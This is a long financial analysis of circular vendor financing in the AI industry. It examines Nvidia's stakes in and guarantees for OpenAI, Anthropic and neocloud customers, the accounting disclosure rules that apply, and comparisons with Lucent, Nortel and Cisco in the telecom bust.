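In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the school, estimates the wider damage. He assumes, as a stress test and not a forecast, that AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion. He calculates that lenders would then lose about $60 billion to $140 billion, or roughly a dollar for every hundred lost on shares.

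The lenders' losses would fall first on private-credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, and through them on pension plans and endowments. Hepp expects a long run of restructurings and write-downs, with banks suffering less than in 2008. His estimate is rough, partly because nobody publishes a reliable total for private lending to AI projects. Still, it suggests that most of the danger is in share prices, so fund managers have more reason to worry than bank regulators.

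### The same sale with a guarantee

The chipmaker could guarantee a $10 billion bank loan to the customer instead of buying a stake. It would again report $7 billion of profit, but this time its cash would also rise by $7 billion, so its accounts would look even more like those of an ordinary sale.

If the customer fails before repaying anything and the used chips are worthless, the chipmaker owes the bank $10 billion and ends up $3 billion short, as it did with the stake. If the bank can sell the chips for $4 billion, the chipmaker pays only $6 billion and ends up $1 billion ahead. A guarantor's outcome therefore depends on the resale price of used chips, which will probably be lowest when several AI companies are in trouble at once.

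Hepp gives the real example of a company that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created in June 2026 to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt. Because of that promise, the senior lenders accepted an interest rate close to Broadcom's own borrowing rate.

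But Anthropic is most likely to default during a general AI slump, when Broadcom's chip sales would also be falling. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed risky debt before the 2008 crisis and were weakest when investors needed them. Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent in Ohio has the same flaw.

### What companies have to disclose

American accounting rules require a company that guarantees someone else's debt to describe each guarantee, state the most it might have to pay and disclose any collateral. The company must also record a liability, but only for the guarantee's estimated value, which can be close to zero if default looks unlikely.

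Late in 2025 Nvidia had one guarantee, which could cost it at most $860 million, according to a company memo quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*. A third party held $470 million as security, and Nvidia considered the guarantee's value insignificant. By October 2026 the maximum for all Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion, more than 130 times as much. An investor could find that growth in the notes to the accounts but might see little of it on the balance sheet.

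Leases work similarly. A company reports a lease in its notes when it signs, but adds the debt to its balance sheet only when the lease begins. Hepp cites the rating agency S&P, which counted about $675 billion in leases that the hyperscalers had signed but that had not yet begun.

The rules also require a supplier to deduct from its sales any money or shares it gives a customer, unless it gets something of equal value in return. AMD therefore has to treat the shares it promised OpenAI as a discount, but it values them as of the day it granted them. If AMD's share price later rises sharply, OpenAI will have received a much bigger discount than AMD's sales figures show. Morgan Stanley's analysts were warning about this sort of problem when they said such deals obscure the real price of the chips, Wallstreetcn reports.

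A supplier that buys a customer's shares at a fair price gets something of equal value, so it reports its sales to that customer in full. But if the customer is private, there is no stock-market price to show whether the supplier overpaid.

Investors learn less about who is buying. A company must disclose that a customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it needn't name the customer. Tully notes that in one quarter of 2025 Nvidia got 52% of its sales from three customers it didn't identify. Analysts believed they were Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which can pay for their purchases without supplier financing. CoreWeave has disclosed some vendor-financing debt without saying which vendor provided it, according to MishTalk's *Circular Investment Deals in AI Look Similar to the Dot-Com Bubble*, a blog post that relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

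Companies must also report significant dealings with related parties, which include firms they control or strongly influence. Accountants usually presume such influence at 20% of the votes. Nvidia owned about 9% of CoreWeave in March 2026, by Morgan Stanley's figures, so a supplier can be very important to a customer and stay well under the threshold. Below that level, no general rule requires the supplier to state how much of its revenue came from companies it had funded, which is the figure an investor would most need to test the argument.

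The customers' accounts could fill the gap, but private companies have no general duty to publish theirs. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's online map of the deals, puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895 billion, a figure taken from the company's filing for its planned share sale.

Official filings temper some of the excitement. Global Finance's *The Circle Game* points out that two months after the $100 billion OpenAI announcement, Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that there was "no assurance" of a final agreement. That warning made it less surprising when the plan later shrank.

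Even with complete accounts from every company, adding up their revenue wouldn't measure demand. Suppose users pay an AI developer $100 and it passes $20 to a cloud company under a revenue-sharing agreement. If both companies count the $20 as revenue, their combined revenue is $120, although users spent only $100. Morgan Stanley's analysts list this double counting among seven risks in the deals.

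### Morgan Stanley, Krugman and the Bank of England

Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth-management arm, has the job closest to Brookes's among the prominent people who make this argument. She worries most about the debt of Nvidia's customers. She told Tully that "the ones they're funding are weaker", and that Nvidia's help lets them borrow. 3DTested quotes her as saying that "interlocking and circular revenue relationships" had become more common and that these connections between companies create systemic risk.

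In September 2025 Shalett feared that the industry would have a "Cisco moment" within 24 months, according to Fortune (2025). Cisco, which makes network equipment, was one of the most valuable companies in the world before its shares collapsed in the dot-com crash.

In 2025 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that some AI revenue might be the same money moving between companies, and that one couldn't dismiss concerns that "circular flows of money are a warning sign". Smith quotes that line and commentators still repeat it, but Krugman's recent case rests mostly on other grounds.

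Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, argued on 29 October that lenders were losing confidence. Since the summer, the cost of insuring against default had soared for several AI companies. It was highest for CoreWeave, and Oracle was under growing strain. He predicted that companies would have to postpone or cancel many of their projects, and thought this might let the bubble deflate gently. He did not discuss circular deals, but if he is right about the lenders, weak customers will need more help from their suppliers just when giving it is most dangerous.

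Krugman has also wavered on whether there is a bubble. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation he published on 14 November, he called himself "surprisingly uncertain". By 23 November AI shares had fallen sharply, and in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* Krugman (2026) was more confident that there was one. He pointed to the total value of American shares relative to the economy and doubted that today's leading AI companies would keep the profits from the technology, and neither reason depends on circular financing.

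The Bank of England's opinion carries more weight because it has no shares to sell and can ask banks for information that journalists never see. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, eight weeks after Brookes's talk, described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to the report, the rapid growth of this financing was deepening connections across the global financial system and making stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

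Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. The Bank estimated their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. Much of the opacity comes from special purpose vehicles, companies that each hold one project and its debts. Hyperscalers support these vehicles with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, and the Bank warned that outsiders find it hard to judge whether the hyperscalers could meet all those obligations. The commitments could become harder to meet if people began to expect less revenue from AI.

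The Bank's findings support the claim that supplier money spreads losses better than the claim that it inflates sales. The Bank is concerned about hidden obligations and how losses might spread. In the findings Morningstar reports, it doesn't accuse chipmakers of inflating their sales. The guarantees in question also come from rich hyperscalers, whereas Shalett worries about weak companies that depend on Nvidia's support.

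The companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, but the Bank found that spillovers to other markets were limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. It warned that a more severe shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

### Fraud and missing demand

Some critics compare the deals to accounting scandals. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American housing before 2008, has likened Nvidia's support for its customers to the practices of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Global Finance reports that he was betting against Nvidia's shares at the time. Nvidia rejected such comparisons in its memo.

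Circular financing isn't fraud by itself. In Smith's example of a fraudulent version, two start-ups secretly agree to buy the same amount of advertising from each other, and both report higher revenue although neither has gained anything. This is known as round-tripping, and it happened occasionally in the dot-com years. Nvidia and OpenAI, however, announced their plans publicly, and OpenAI gets processors it needs to run its business. Tully, who is much more critical of Nvidia than Smith is, also declines to call its deals round-tripping.

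A circular deal also does not prove that real demand is missing. Even IEEE ComSoc concedes that the Wall Street lending plan for Nvidia's customers "does not mean the demand is fictitious". A customer may take its supplier's money because it is cheaper. If outsiders would have lent the young AI company the full $10 billion at a slightly higher interest rate, the chipmaker's investment created no sales and only changed who carried the risk. If they would have lent only $4 billion, the other $6 billion of sales existed only because the chipmaker paid for them. The chipmaker's accounts would look the same either way, so an investor has to judge which case applies from the customer's own income and the terms on which outsiders will lend to it.

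## The argument that the deals are sound business

Defenders of the deals mostly accept that suppliers are funding their customers, but they don't think it is a bad sign. They argue that a chipmaker with more cash than it needs would be foolish to turn away fast-growing customers that banks are not yet willing to fund in full.

### Why a supplier would fund its customers

Kress defended the deals on Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call and raised the criticism herself. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently."

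Kress said that the leading AI developers lack the computing power to meet their customers' rapidly growing demand. To get it, they need data centres that they can't finance on their own credit. Nvidia can therefore speed up their growth by putting its own money and credit behind them. In return it gets orders, and shares in companies that Kress expects to become the largest technology businesses in history.

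Neoclouds have a similar problem, because lenders usually want one large customer to commit to a data centre for years, while many neoclouds would rather rent to a variety of customers. Nvidia's promise to pay for part of the capacity takes the place of that commitment. Because Nvidia also collects a share of the rent above a minimum, Kress said, "we get paid twice".

She added that Nvidia was "not making loans" and that independent lenders assessed every deal on its merits. But she had just explained that Nvidia's promises give lenders the confidence to finance the neoclouds' projects, so a lender with such a promise is partly assessing Nvidia.

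Nvidia also has a strategic reason to help smaller customers. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products while developing their own chips to replace them, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). Neoclouds and AI developers bought the other $47.5 billion. Tunguz writes that this second group builds no competing chips, which is a fair description of the neoclouds but less true of the developers. On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing chips. Huang replied that such chips tend to serve one purpose or one cloud, whereas Nvidia's systems can do every stage of AI work anywhere.

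Denny Fish, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, made a broader defence a year earlier in *Dispelling the boogeyman of AI circularity* (Fish, 2025). He prefers the word "flywheel" to "circularity", arguing that more computing power leads to better AI, which attracts more paying users, whose money pays for more computing power. Fish accepts that vendor financing went wrong in the 1990s, but blames suppliers who sold on credit in the hope that demand would appear later. He thinks today's suppliers are responding to a shortage, and cites forecasts that annual spending on AI infrastructure could rise from $600 billion in 2025 to as much as $4 trillion by 2030. However, those forecasts cover what the industry will spend, and the dispute is over whether users will pay enough to justify it.

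Fish argues that a supplier that lends to a customer may care mainly about this year's orders, but one that owns shares in the customer benefits only if the customer succeeds. This overlooks the supplier's profit on the chips it sells to the customer. If the customer spent all of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's systems, the gross profit, at a margin of about 75%, would make up for losing three quarters of the stake.

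Janus Henderson labels Fish's article a marketing communication and attaches information about related funds. The firm also says that it and its employees may own the shares he discusses.

### The size of the deals

UBS estimated the scale of circular financing in October 2025. It assumed that OpenAI would install its first gigawatt of Nvidia systems in the second half of 2026, at a total cost of $50 billion to $60 billion. Nvidia would receive about $35 billion of that, or 13% of the $272 billion in revenue that analysts then expected for 2026. Nvidia might then invest $10 billion in OpenAI. UBS called the scale significant but "not overwhelming". The bank was recommending AI shares to its clients at the time, with about 23% of the suggested AI holdings in semiconductor companies.

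Nvidia's revenue has grown much faster than those analysts expected. It took in $212 billion in the two quarters to 25 October 2026 alone. Based on figures in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), analysts' August forecasts implied about $396 billion for the financial year ending in January 2027. Nvidia also earns more revenue from each gigawatt, about $40 billion with its newest systems. One gigawatt for OpenAI would therefore be about 10% of a year's revenue, slightly less than UBS estimated.

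But Nvidia now supports far more than one gigawatt for one customer. Kress forecast that about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year would come from AI developers that the company expects to help with its own balance sheet. If revenue grows by 70%, as Nvidia forecast in August, that share would be worth about $168 billion, almost five times UBS's $35 billion. Fish's estimate that the deals could account for just 10% of Nvidia's possible sales also looks out of date.

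The share of supported sales may be higher than a quarter. Kress said that the rest of Nvidia's products would go to "investment-grade customers or those that are backed by one", but she didn't say whether that includes neoclouds backed by Nvidia.

The sums look smaller beside Nvidia's profits. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI developers, less than its operating profit of $63.7 billion for the quarter to July alone. In the next quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, so it was not short of cash. Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion under its guarantees, about one and a half quarters' operating profit at the October rate, but it would be most likely to owe that much when its profits were falling.

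The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for its smaller customers. *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) divides the total into more than $7 billion of investments and $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments. The $164.5 billion equals the sum of the $108.5 billion of guarantees, $36 billion of AI cloud agreements and $20 billion of leases in Nvidia's July accounts. If The Information added up those items, $105 billion of this relates to OpenAI's campus in Ohio, which leaves less than $60 billion for the neoclouds.

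### Whether someone else would buy the chips

Kress told investors that Nvidia's risk was limited because its systems suit many kinds of AI work, last a long time and can be moved to another customer. This is probably the most important defence, because these qualities would protect Nvidia even if one of its favoured customers failed.

Nvidia's forecasts allow a rough test of how much it depends on the AI developers it supports. For every $100 of sales this financial year, its customers want $200 of products next year, but Nvidia expects to be able to supply only $170. About $42.50 of that would go to those developers. If one of them failed, the customers still waiting for the other $30 of products could easily buy its share. If all of them failed, those customers could replace at most 70% of the lost sales, and probably less, because some of them work for the developers.

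There is also good evidence of demand from companies that need no financial help. Kress announced in August that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia processors by mid-2028.

Other evidence suggests that chips were less scarce than Nvidia said. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huang had told his finance team that big cloud providers planned to use other chips. This left Nvidia committed to buying more wafers and memory than it needed. According to the report, Huang and Kress began to question the returns on some of the financing deals about a month after Nvidia announced its financing programme in July. Yet on 26 August Kress told investors that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of January 2028, and that the returns on Nvidia's investments would be excellent. The two accounts are hard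 to reconcile, though both could be true if the surplus was temporary or the shortage was in other components.

In October Huang told neocloud executives to get their customers to pay upfront. People who heard him told the *Journal* that he also said he didn't need the neoclouds: "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" If he meant it, Nvidia had another willing buyer, presumably Elon Musk's SpaceX, which Nvidia has also funded. Moving processors from one customer Nvidia supports to another would keep up sales without reducing its dependence on such customers.

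The shortage also raises the question of why Nvidia would fund its customers' purchases, since a company with a queue of buyers paying cash has little need to do so. Nvidia can answer that it is planning for years when the queue may be shorter and the hyperscalers may have better chips of their own. That is a sensible reason to invest, but it implies that today's shortage may end before the commitments do.

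### ING and Allspring on the wider risk

In early August 2026, before Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee, DW asked two investment professionals whether the connections between AI companies were dangerous. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, who covers technology for the Dutch bank ING, saw no "systemic industry-wide risk". He accepted that some companies would disappoint, but thought Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were strong enough to limit the damage. He also disagreed that the deals were financial engineering, because he thought they helped the companies reach more customers and sped up AI adoption.

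AI shares fell in November with little damage to other markets, which gives Slijkerman's view some support. But he relies on the strength of the largest companies, which the Bank of England warned is hard for outsiders to judge.

Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, agreed that the biggest companies' cash and credit reduced the risk in the near term. He was more worried about interest rates. AI companies expect to make most of their profits many years from now, and higher rates reduce what those profits are worth today. A profit of $10 billion due in ten years is worth $6.8 billion now if investors require a return of 4% a year, but $5.6 billion, or 17% less, if they require 6%. The same change reduces the value of a profit due next year by about 2%.

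Tan thought rates might matter more than the availability of money, but by October availability had become a problem for the weakest companies. Parekh reports that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds had risen above 15%, which reflects investors' doubts about CoreWeave more than interest rates in general. Circular deals make Nvidia more sensitive to both higher rates and scarcer funding, because it owns shares in companies whose profits are far off and has promised to support others that need to borrow.

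Allspring sells investment funds and so benefits when people remain invested, though DW doesn't say whether Tan's portfolios hold Nvidia or its customers.

### Disagreement inside Quilter

Quilter's portfolios hold American technology shares, and its staff have published several views on whether those shares are in a bubble.

Barringer, of Quilter Cheviot, was the most optimistic. In Quilter's July 2026 press release, written after a sharp fall in AI shares, he pointed to strong growth in cloud sales at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and to AI's contribution to advertising revenue at Alphabet and Meta. He also noted that valuations were well below those of March 2000.

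Barringer's most interesting evidence was that employees were using so many tokens, the units of text in which developers measure the use of their models, that some companies had begun to limit them. He did not discuss circular financing, but the limits are relevant to it because an employer that has to ration AI is a real customer from outside the loop. They also show that some employers find the bills too high, and Barringer acknowledged that the limits could slow the developers' growth.

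CJ Cowan, who manages some of the Cirilium portfolios, was more sceptical in Quilter's *Navigating market anxiety and the AI narrative* (2025). His colleague Jensen-Humphreys had argued that the rise in the largest AI-related shares was not a classic bubble because the companies' earnings had already grown strongly. Cowan agreed that real earnings were a definite improvement on the late 1990s. But he said they came from "speculative investment from elsewhere", such as Alphabet and Meta betting that AI would cut their costs and bring in new revenue, so the speculation had moved from shareholders to companies.

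Cowan's argument applies even where no supplier funds its customer. If Meta buys processors with its own advertising profits, the sale isn't circular, but it won't recur if Meta decides the bet has failed. This weakens Barringer's point about valuations, because a share can look cheap relative to expected earnings when those earnings depend on another company's willingness to keep betting. It also weakens his suggestion that the AI trade was maturing because the best performers of 2026 were makers of memory, power chips and chipmaking equipment. Those companies' sales depend on the same data-centre spending.

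Even so, Cowan thought the rally in large American companies might have further to run, but he said Quilter was not looking to chase it.

### Which defences work for which deals

Fish wrote when the best-known deals involved shares. By August 2026 Nvidia's largest single commitment was a guarantee, and several of the arguments for buying a stake in a customer don't apply to guaranteeing its obligations.

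| Defence | Equity stake | Guarantee | Promise to buy capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier gains if the customer thrives | Yes, its shares rise | Only through more sales | Sometimes, through a share of the rent |
| The supplier can stop if the customer disappoints | Yes, before the next payment | Only where support is still optional | Not until the agreement ends |
| The supplier can afford the loss | It has already paid | Probably, but the bill would come in a slump | Probably, but the bill would come in a slump |
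| Another customer can take over | This saves sales but not the stake | Yes, if data centres hold their value | Yes, if demand for computing holds up |

UBS emphasised the second of these defences, writing that Nvidia's later investments in OpenAI would depend on progress in making money from AI. In fact they depended on OpenAI installing Nvidia's equipment, which it could do without making a profit. Nvidia did turn out to be free to invest much less than planned. It has much less freedom in Ohio, where it can decline to support the second half of the site but cannot withdraw from the first half even if OpenAI's prospects worsen.

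The Ohio guarantee also has protections for Nvidia. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same rent and then try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* lists the commitment on the buildings' value alongside support for rent and power bills, so Dina goes slightly too far in concluding that Nvidia is supporting the value of the buildings and not the rent.

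These protections would work well if OpenAI failed while other AI companies were thriving. Land with a large power supply is scarce, and it should keep its value far longer than a processor. But in a general slump, a new tenant would be unlikely to pay the same rent, and a buyer would offer less. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. If the requirement to use Nvidia's equipment on the campus outlasted OpenAI's lease, it might deter a hyperscaler that preferred its own chips.

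The best argument for the guarantee is the sales it could bring Nvidia. At $40 billion a gigawatt, filling the first 4.25 gigawatts once would generate $170 billion, and OpenAI might replace the equipment several times over the 20-year lease. At Nvidia's forecast gross margin of at least 72%, the first $170 billion would yield about $122 billion of gross profit, so Nvidia could pay the maximum $105 billion under the guarantee and still come out ahead. This assumes that OpenAI had bought and paid for all the equipment, and would not have bought the same amount without the guarantee.

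### The need for other people's money

OpenAI would have to find that $170 billion, which the guarantee doesn't cover. UBS's example has the same gap. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion and Nvidia contributes $10 billion, OpenAI needs another $40 billion to $50 billion from its customers, investors and lenders. Defenders can fairly say that most of the money isn't circular, but a smaller contribution from the supplier leaves the customer more dependent on other sources of money.

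Parekh explains that Nvidia's investments help neoclouds pay for the part of a project that lenders won't finance. This works only while lenders will finance the rest at an interest rate the neoclouds can afford. In the earlier example of a loop, CoreWeave borrowed $4 billion against a contract worth $1.2 billion a year. At 8%, it would pay $320 million a year in interest. At 15%, it would pay $600 million, half of the contract's annual income, before spending anything on electricity or repaying the loan.

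The resale defence has the same weakness. A neocloud that takes over a failed rival's processors has to borrow too, so a credit shortage could remove the original customer and many of its possible replacements at once. The hyperscalers would be the most dependable buyers, but they are also the most able to switch to their own chips. The Information's comparison of Nvidia with a central bank fails here because Nvidia cannot create money in a panic and has only its cash, its profits and its ability to borrow.

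Nvidia has begun to give its customers less help. The *Journal* reported that it had paused some deals by the end of August, and that Kress, by then interim chief executive, was expected to cut back further. Tunguz calculates that the share of data-centre sales going to neoclouds and AI developers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the quarter to October, as Nvidia tightened its terms. In dollars, those sales still rose from about $40 billion to $47.5 billion. Growth despite less help is encouraging for the defenders, although customers had probably arranged much of the financing before the pullback began.

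## How closely the deals resemble the dot-com and telecom bubble

In the dot-com years, makers of network equipment lent money to telecom start-ups that couldn't repay it. Investors also paid far too much for technology shares, including shares in companies that had lent very little. The headline on Brookes's talk refers to the financing, but fund investors lost most of their money when share prices fell. The AI deals resemble the dot-com lending more closely than AI share prices resemble those of March 2000, at least on the most widely quoted measure.

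### Lucent, Nortel and Cisco

Lucent, Nortel and Cisco made equipment that carries telephone calls and internet traffic. In 1996 the United States opened local telephone service to competition, and start-ups began building their own networks. They needed equipment long before they had enough subscribers to pay for it, so the manufacturers lent them money.

Lucent made the largest lending commitments, which Tunguz (2025), in *Circular Financing*, puts at $8.1 billion, or 24% of its $33.6 billion revenue in the 2000 financial year. Nortel had extended $3.1 billion, with $1.4 billion outstanding, and Cisco had promised $2.4 billion. Nortel's $3.1 billion and Cisco's $2.4 billion were each roughly a tenth of a year's revenue, which was about $30 billion for Nortel in 2000 and about $22 billion for Cisco in the year to July 2001.

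The start-ups also depended on outside investors, whose funding, according to Tunguz, fell from billions of dollars in January 2001 to nothing by April. Between 2000 and 2003, 47 of these companies went bankrupt. One was Winstar, to which Lucent had committed $2 billion. Winstar filed for bankruptcy after it ran short of cash and Lucent refused it a final $90 million. Lucent wrote off $700 million.

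Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts in 2001 and another $1.3 billion in 2002. The total is 43% of what it had promised to lend, and probably a larger share of what its customers borrowed. Tunguz also writes that between 33% and 80% of the manufacturers' loans went uncollected, but this range is less reliable than Lucent's own provisions because he credits it only to unspecified "industry analysis".

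Bad debts were only part of Lucent's trouble. Its revenue also fell 69%, from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. The drop in its underlying business was smaller, because Lucent spun off two large divisions, Avaya and Agere, during those years. Excluding them, annual sales still fell by more than $16 billion, or nearly 60%, between 2000 and 2002.

Customers that Lucent had never financed must account for much of that loss. Even if start-ups had spent the whole $8.1 billion in a single year, it would have covered only about half of the loss. The established phone companies cut their spending too. Two of them, AT&T and Verizon, together provided 23% of Lucent's revenue in 2000 and did not need a supplier's loan to buy equipment.

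This weakens a common defence of the AI deals, which is that Nvidia's biggest customers are rich. Rich customers will pay for what they have ordered, but they can still stop placing new orders.

Cisco's history is the more useful one for a fund manager. The company had lent modestly and survived, yet its shares lost almost 90% of their value and did not regain their March 2000 level until December 2025. In 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of parts and products it no longer expected to sell. Its shareholders suffered mainly because they had paid too much and orders fell, both of which could have happened without any vendor financing.

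### Capacity swaps

Critics also compare the AI deals to the trades that telecom companies made with each other. *The artificial intelligence web of deals*, a commentary from the fund manager Montgomery, describes how WorldCom and Global Crossing inflated their reported growth by swapping network capacity.

Suppose one company has spare capacity on a cable under the Atlantic and another has spare capacity on one under the Pacific. Each pays the other $100 million for 20 years' use, so the payments cancel out. If each counts its sale immediately but spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports $100 million of revenue and $95 million of profit in the first year, even though nobody else has paid them anything.

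Some swaps made sense because a company might need a route it lacked. Companies made others mainly to fill a gap in a quarter's sales. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, later accused Qwest of fraud for counting revenue from capacity sales too early. It brought a lesser case against Global Crossing for not telling investors enough about its swaps. WorldCom collapsed mainly because it had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, rather than because of swaps.

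In a swap, both companies are sellers, and neither has to make anything new or find anyone to use it. They can repeat the trade every quarter with almost no cash. When Nvidia invests in OpenAI, Nvidia has to build the processors, and OpenAI has to install them and find users. Tunguz quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as confirming in 2025 that "Most of the money will go back to Nvidia". But Nvidia is left with shares in OpenAI, which are worth something only if OpenAI's own customers keep paying.

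The closest AI counterpart to a swap is Nvidia's practice of selling processors to cloud companies and renting computing time from them, which is less well known than the OpenAI investment. As of July 2026, Nvidia had promised to spend $29 billion on cloud services for its own research and software, in addition to the $36 billion of agreements that support neoclouds. It does not name the providers, but nearly every large cloud company buys its processors. Nvidia has a real use for the computing time, whereas many of the telecom companies had no real use for what they bought. Still, an outsider can't tell whether Nvidia would rent as much from companies that bought their chips elsewhere.

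### Nvidia's promises beside Lucent's

In October 2025 Tunguz calculated that Nvidia's investments in its customers came to 67% of its annual revenue, 2.8 times Lucent's ratio. His $110 billion total included a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI that never happened in that form, so he overstated Nvidia's exposure at the time, but Nvidia has since taken on other obligations.

Lucent's commitments most resemble Nvidia's guarantees, since both put the supplier at risk if a customer can't pay its debts. The ceiling on Nvidia's guarantees was $118 billion, or 33% of its revenue of about $362 billion in the year to 25 October 2026.

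However, most of the $118 billion is not yet at risk because it relates to a guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, which has not been built. Without that guarantee, the maximum is about $13 billion, or 4% of revenue.

A wider count adds Nvidia's promises to rent capacity from neoclouds, the leases it hopes to pass on, and its commitments to buy more shares. Together with the guarantees, these came to about $190 billion in the July accounts, including the Ohio deal signed in August. That was 63% of the previous year's revenue, which is close to Tunguz's figure, although the two figures cover mostly different deals. The wider count is on the high side because it includes shares in companies that don't buy from Nvidia and rental commitments that may shrink.

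| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans or guarantees promised | $8.1 billion | $118 billion |
| As a share of a year's revenue | 24% | 33%, or 4% without Ohio |
| Wider count of promises | No comparable figure | About $190 billion, 63% of revenue |
| Promised loans or guarantees against operating cash flow | More than 26 years' worth | About ten months' worth |
| Spent on shares in other companies | No comparable figure | $42.4 billion in six months, 24% of revenue |

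The two companies differ most in the cash-flow row. Tunguz puts Lucent's operating cash flow in 2000 at $304 million, so Lucent had promised customers money that its business was not producing.

Nvidia's operations produced roughly $70 billion in cash in the six months to July 2026. That estimate is its net income of $118 billion, minus $23.7 billion of non-cash gains on its shareholdings and about $35 billion tied up in customers' unpaid bills and inventories, plus non-cash expenses and bills Nvidia had yet to pay.

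On the same estimate, the $42.4 billion that Nvidia spent on other companies' shares was nearly 60% of its operating cash flow, compared with 24% of its revenue. Over those six months it also spent about $46 billion on dividends and share buybacks, and in June it borrowed $25 billion. Nvidia could stop the buybacks if it needed the money, but Lucent had too little cash coming in to rely on that option.

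One of Lucent's warning signs has appeared at Nvidia on a small scale. The amount customers owed Lucent grew by $5.4 billion in 1998 and 1999, while its cash flow lagged behind its profits. At Nvidia, unpaid customer bills rose 64% in the six months to July, while quarterly revenue rose 41%. Nvidia says it gives extra time to pay only to customers with investment-grade credit, so the increase probably reflects large orders from strong companies more than weak companies struggling to pay.

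All the revenue ratios would worsen in a slump. If Nvidia's sales fell by 60%, about as far as Lucent's did, the $118 billion ceiling would rise from 33% to 82% of a year's revenue, even if Nvidia signed no more guarantees.

Nvidia would then also face Cisco's problem with unsold parts. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's results, puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion in July. That is more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of the orders. But the total is over three times the ceiling on its guarantees, so if AI spending fell sharply, Nvidia might lose more on these orders than on the customers it had helped.

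### The largest customers

Nvidia relies more on its largest customers than Lucent did. Tunguz found that two customers provided 39% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, while Lucent's top two provided 23%. Hyperscalers accounted for 52% of Nvidia's sales in the October 2026 quarter.

The money customers owe Nvidia is even more concentrated. Five companies owed 70% of it in July, according to Nvidia, and the largest owed 22%. Some of these companies may be manufacturers that build Nvidia's processors into servers for someone else, so these figures don't show exactly who uses the chips.

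Tunguz found the customers' finances reassuring. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $451 billion of operating cash flow in 2024, whereas the telecom start-ups were quickly spending borrowed money. But the start-ups resemble the neoclouds and AI developers more closely than they do the hyperscalers, whose nearest counterparts are AT&T and Verizon. The hyperscalers have more reason to stop buying than the phone companies had, because they are designing their own chips.

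Demand is a better reason to think the AI companies are in a stronger position. In 2025 Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business both reported a shortage of computing capacity, and in August 2026 Nvidia's management still described its systems as fully used. Telecom companies, by contrast, had laid far more cable than their traffic required.

One popular statistic exaggerates that contrast. Tunguz writes that fibre networks used less than 0.002% of their capacity in 2000, and that speeds could have risen 60,000-fold. These appear to be the same number, since one divided by 60,000 is about 0.0017%. The figure compares the traffic with what the fibre might have carried with much better equipment. There was certainly a glut, but this figure doesn't show its size because it doesn't measure how many cables lay idle.

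If AI demand disappointed, lenders might recover less than the owners of the cables eventually did. Fibre can last for decades, and later companies found uses for it, but processors age much faster. Tunguz cites an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavily used processors survive for one to three years, although most large cloud companies spread their cost over five or six. One engineer's estimate is weak evidence, but even a working processor loses value when a better one appears.

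### Accounting fraud, then and now

Lucent also misreported its sales, though its lending did not by itself break any rules. The SEC charged it with manipulating $1.15 billion of revenue and $470 million of pre-tax profit in its 2000 financial year. Among other things, Lucent had counted $452 million of equipment as sold while distributors still held it, and had secretly allowed some distributors to return goods. It paid a $25 million fine for failing to cooperate with the investigation.

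The disputed revenue was about 3% of Lucent's total for the year, so fraud can't explain why its sales later collapsed. But the fraud made the company look healthier for longer, which mattered to anyone deciding whether to hold the shares.

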